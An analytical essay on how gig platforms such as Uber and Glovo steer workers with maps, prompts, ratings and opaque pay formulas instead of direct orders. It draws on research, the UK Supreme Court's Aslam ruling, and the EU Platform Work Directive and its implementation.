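A company that gives people work through an app can both steer them and give them orders, whereas a savings provider can recommend a fund or list it first but can't order a customer to buy it. Suppose a delivery company wants a courier to keep working until ten on a Friday evening. It can assign him the shift and suspend his account if he leaves early. Or it can colour his part of town red on a map of high-paying areas, show him that he is £8 short of last Friday's earnings, and queue his next delivery before he has finished the current one. The company gets its deliveries either way if enough couriers respond, but only the first method looks like employment.

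### Orders and prompts in the Uber app

Rosenblat and Stark (2016), in *Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries*, described how Uber both instructed and steered its drivers. Over nine months in 2014 and 2015, they followed five online forums for Uber drivers, collected about 1,350 posts and other items, and interviewed seven drivers. Forum users may have more complaints than other drivers, and the study doesn't measure how many drivers did what the app told or encouraged them to do. But it documents features that could affect anyone who drove for Uber at the time.

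Some of these features came close to orders. When a passenger requested a ride, a driver had about 15 seconds to accept it, without seeing the destination or the fare. Uber required drivers to accept a high share of requests, such as 80% or 90%, and to cancel few of them. Drivers risked *deactivation*, the suspension or permanent loss of their account, if they cancelled unprofitable trips or if their average rating fell below about 4.6 out of 5.

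Other features left the decision to the driver. A map showed where high demand had raised fares, which Uber called surge pricing. This shapes the choice of where to drive, but it isn't a nudge in Thaler and Sunstein's sense because it changes what a driver earns. Uber also offered some drivers a guaranteed hourly wage if they opted in, accepted 90% of requests, completed a trip every hour and stayed online for at least 50 minutes of each hour. These terms came close to a scheduled shift, though nobody had assigned the driver's hours. Susser and colleagues mention another feature, which automatically queued the next ride.

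When a driver tried to log off, Uber's app might reply that demand was very high in the area and add, "Make more money, don't stop now!" Rosenblat and Stark call this message a nudge, but it tells the driver what to do, so it is closer to what Hobbes called exhortation.

The information behind the prompts was often poor. Drivers sometimes reached a surge area to find that the surge had ended, or received a request from a neighbouring area at a lower rate. Uber also described predicted demand in much the same language as measured demand. When one driver complained that a supposedly busy night was quiet, a support worker explained that the forecast came from previous years' data.

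Rosenblat and Stark argue that a nudge from an employer involves more control than a suggestion to a customer. For example, Uber emailed drivers about behaviour that passengers rated highly. In a California lawsuit, Uber called these messages suggestions but acknowledged that some drivers believed they had to follow them. Their belief is understandable, since they could lose their accounts over a low rating.

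### Why a platform might prefer to steer

Many rights at work, such as a minimum wage and paid holiday, don't cover self-employed people. Courts in many countries look at how far a company directs and controls someone's work when deciding whether that person is really self-employed. A company that gives fewer orders therefore has a better chance of avoiding the cost of these rights.

Suppose the delivery company needs 50 extra couriers for four hours on Friday evening, or 200 hours of work. If employing them added £3 an hour in holiday pay, sick pay and insurance, it would cost an extra £600 that evening, and the company would owe similar amounts on all its other shifts. If a bonus of £1.50 an hour shown on the map attracted the same 50 couriers, it would cost £300.

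The company also doesn't need any particular courier to obey. If 500 couriers see the map and 50 respond, the company has enough couriers, even though all 500 were free to stay at home. A court that looks only at one courier's freedom could miss how much control the company has over its workforce as a whole.

Platforms in Spain have reorganised to avoid employment duties. The country's Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that food couriers should count as employees, and the Rider Law followed in 2021. According to EUobserver, some companies then changed their practices, but the largest, Glovo, kept using self-employed riders. Social Europe's *EU pushes to reclassify platform workers, but how will platforms react?* reports research on one platform whose operational changes did little to make riders less subordinate. The researchers considered the changes a clear attempt to evade the law, and found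 that the authorities had enforced no penalties against the company a year after the law took effect. The authorities are now seeking about €450 million from Glovo in contributions and fines.

Platforms can avoid being employers by subcontracting as well as by steering workers. In *Employees without Employers*, Bronowicka and Kocher (2026) describe subcontracting as a structural problem in German food delivery and support a ban on it.

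### What the UK Supreme Court counted as control

In *Uber BV and others v Aslam and others* (2021), the UK Supreme Court considered how Uber's methods affected its drivers' legal status. Two London drivers, Yaseen Aslam and James Farrar, brought the test claims. They wanted the rights of "workers", a category in UK law between employees and the self-employed. Workers are entitled to the minimum wage and paid leave, but not to protection from unfair dismissal. Uber argued that drivers worked for themselves and that it was only their booking agent, and its contract called the driver "Customer".

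The Court considered how the work was done, not just the contract, and ruled for the drivers. The table shows how it treated Uber's main methods.

| Method | Effect on the driver | The Court's view |
|---|---|---|
| Fares set by the app | He could not charge more | Control "of major importance" |
| Hidden destination | He could not refuse a trip because of where it went | Control over his choice of trips |
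| Monitoring of refused trips | Warnings, then ten minutes locked out of the app | Control, which an internal Uber document called a "penalty" |
| Suggested route | Possibly lower pay if he left it and the passenger complained | Control, though the route was optional |
| Passenger ratings | Warnings, then deactivation if his average stayed below 4.4 | "A classic form of subordination" |

Hiding the destination is the clearest example of shaping. Uber withheld a fact that might have led the driver to refuse a trip to the airport, without telling him to accept it. The Court treated this as control, as it did the lockout.

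Its reasoning on ratings depends on whether the company uses them to inform customers or to discipline workers. A hotel booking site publishes ratings so that customers can choose between hotels, which set their own prices. Uber's passengers couldn't choose a driver by rating, and Uber used the scores to decide which drivers to remove.

The five factors that the Court emphasised do not include surge maps or prompts to stay online. The Court accepted that drivers were free to choose when and where to work, which are the choices that maps and prompts are meant to influence. This did not change the outcome, because Uber's control over drivers who were logged in was enough. But under the judgment, a platform that let drivers set their own fares, showed them every destination, did not penalise them for refusing, and steered only with maps and messages would look more like the hotel site, however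 effective its steering was.

A court in Bologna, Italy, had already ruled in 2020 that Deliveroo's system unlawfully penalised riders who missed work, even through illness or a strike, by giving them less access to later shifts. No one had ordered these riders to work while sick, but the penalty was a less visible way to pressure them.

Steering did not protect Uber's model in Britain in the end. It may have helped for a while, since Uber had held a London licence from May 2012 and the final judgment came in February 2021. Uber's fixed fares and penalties gave the drivers a stronger case than steering alone would have.

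### Pay that drivers can't check

Uber's pricing has since become harder for drivers to understand. Uber used to take a fixed share of each fare in the UK, first 20% and then 25%. In early 2023 it introduced "dynamic pricing" in London, which sets the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately for each trip. The calculation uses the time, the location, the chance that the driver or passenger will cancel, and other factors that Uber doesn't disclose.

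In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), Binns, Stein and colleagues examined the change with 258 UK drivers and Worker Info Exchange, which helps gig workers obtain their data. The drivers used their legal right to request the records Uber held on them, and the researchers pooled the data from over 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024.

| | Before dynamic pricing | After |
|---|---|---|
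| Average hourly pay, including waiting time | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Average hourly pay, excluding waiting time | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's median share of the fare | 25% | 29% |

The pay figures compare the year before the change with the year after, adjusted for inflation and excluding drivers' costs such as fuel. Of 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more. In most months since 2023, drivers spent more time waiting for a job than carrying passengers. The Supreme Court had agreed that drivers were working whenever they were logged in within their licensed area and willing to take trips, but Uber still paid them only from the moment they accepted a trip. Uber can therefore keep more drivers waiting at little cost to itself.

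Uber's average share of the fare stayed at 25%, as the company had said, but Uber took more than half the fare on some trips and paid the driver more than the passenger had paid on others. Its share tended to be larger on expensive trips, where drivers earned less per minute.

Drivers couldn't find this out from the app. Uber had removed passengers' fares from the weekly earnings report, and it bars drivers from asking passengers what they paid. Around the end of 2024, it began showing each driver its average share for the week, but not its share of each trip. One driver told the researchers that they had all agreed to dynamic pricing "because we do not have any other option". He consented in a sense, but it is hard to say that he agreed to a formula he had never seen.

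Some drivers also suspected that the app sent them fewer jobs after they refused one. Binns and colleagues didn't establish that it does. But the belief itself gives drivers a reason to accept bad trips, and an unexplained half-hour without jobs may influence them as a penalty would, even if Uber never intended one.

The researchers tested how far experience still helped drivers predict their pay by training statistical models on one year's trips and using them to predict pay in the next. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and a score below 0 is worse than always guessing the average. A model trained on 2021 scored 0.84 for 2022, but one trained on 2022 scored −54 for 2023. Pay was predictable again in 2024, when a model trained on 2023 scored 0.89. A model trained on 2017 predicted 2023 fairly well, which suggests that something unusual about the 2022 data contributed to the −54.

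The study can't show that dynamic pricing caused the fall in pay. The number of drivers and the demand for rides were changing too, and people who volunteer their data may be unhappier with Uber than most. The evidence on Uber's share of each fare is firmer because it comes directly from the payment records, though these lack about a year of passenger fares from before the change.

A driver knows when he has lost his account, but he may need hundreds of colleagues' records to find out that his share of the fare has shrunk. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million for using automated systems to deactivate drivers without properly informing them or having a person adequately review the decision. According to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026), the investigation followed complaints from 171 French drivers. The fine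 concerned practices from 2018 to 2022, and Uber said it would appeal, so even a penalty that drivers can easily detect can take years to correct.

### What the Platform Work Directive changes

*Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, covers employment status and automated management. About 43 million people in the EU work through platforms, and the European Commission estimates that platforms wrongly classify one in five of them as self-employed.

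According to EU-OSHA (2024), the EU's workplace safety agency, the Directive presumes an employment relationship where there are facts "indicating control and direction". The platform then has to prove otherwise, so a courier no longer has to prove the whole case himself. In the recitals, the European Union (2024) notes that many courts have found real direction and control behind contracts that described people as self-employed.

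Whether steering counts as control depends on the country, because the Directive refers to national law, collective agreements and practice. Fortune (2024) reported that an earlier version with common criteria for the whole EU failed to win enough support in December 2023. A national court that follows the British reasoning could count hidden destinations and ratings as control, while one that looks mainly for explicit orders could overlook them.

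The rules on automated systems matter more for steering, and several of them also protect people who really are self-employed. Platforms must tell workers about the systems that monitor them or make decisions about them. According to Simet and Bacciarelli's *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (2026), only a human may decide to suspend or dismiss someone, and platforms must consult workers' representatives before changing their systems. The Directive also bans processing data about a worker's emotional or psychological state. That should stop a delivery app from timing its prompts to a courier's mood, as the savings app might do with anxious savers.

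Workers can also ask for a human review of significant decisions and contest them, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). These rights are more useful against a suspension than against a change to a pay formula. If a new formula costs a driver 60p a trip, he is unlikely to ask for a review, but over 60 trips a week he loses £36. Consulting workers' representatives before the formula changes would probably protect him better, if they can see how it works.

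Most member states have not yet fully written these protections into national law. The deadline for doing so was 2 December 2026, and Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, reported that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met it. About ten others had finished consultations or published plans, while Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had adopted parts of the Directive. Germany and Denmark were among eight countries without a published draft at the start of December. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*, adds that unions fear some governments will use the process to weaken existing labour laws.

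### Why consumers may be different

A driver who ignores his app may lose his income, while a saver who scrolls past the first fund loses only a little time. Simet and Bacciarelli of Human Rights Watch report that drivers in a dozen countries said they had accepted unsafe rides because refusing could lower their ratings and put their accounts at risk. We can learn little about how shoppers would respond to a prompt from workers who follow it under these conditions. It is also hard to tell how much of Uber's influence came from its maps and messages and how much came from the penalties behind them.

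Workers are also better placed than consumers to discover steering and fight it. They use the same app every day, remember what a trip used to pay, and can compare their experiences through forums and unions. A saver may pick a fund once in ten years and never learn what the app showed anyone else. Drivers needed nearly nine years and a Supreme Court case to establish their status, so consumers facing a personalised ranking could easily wait longer.

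Work platforms' legal incentive to steer rather than instruct applies only partly in other settings. A shop's duties under consumer law don't generally depend on whether it controls its customers, so it has no equivalent reason to avoid giving them instructions. Investment advice is a closer parallel, because the paperwork the EU requires for recommendations gives a provider a reason to list a fund first instead of recommending it.

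The clearest similarity between drivers and consumers is that both lack information. *The Taking Economy*, an essay by a law professor and a technology ethnographer, criticises platforms such as Uber for exploiting what they know and others don't, and proposes updating consumer protection law. A driver who can't see the passenger's fare and a saver who can't see the provider's fee both decide without the figure they need to judge whose interests the app is serving.
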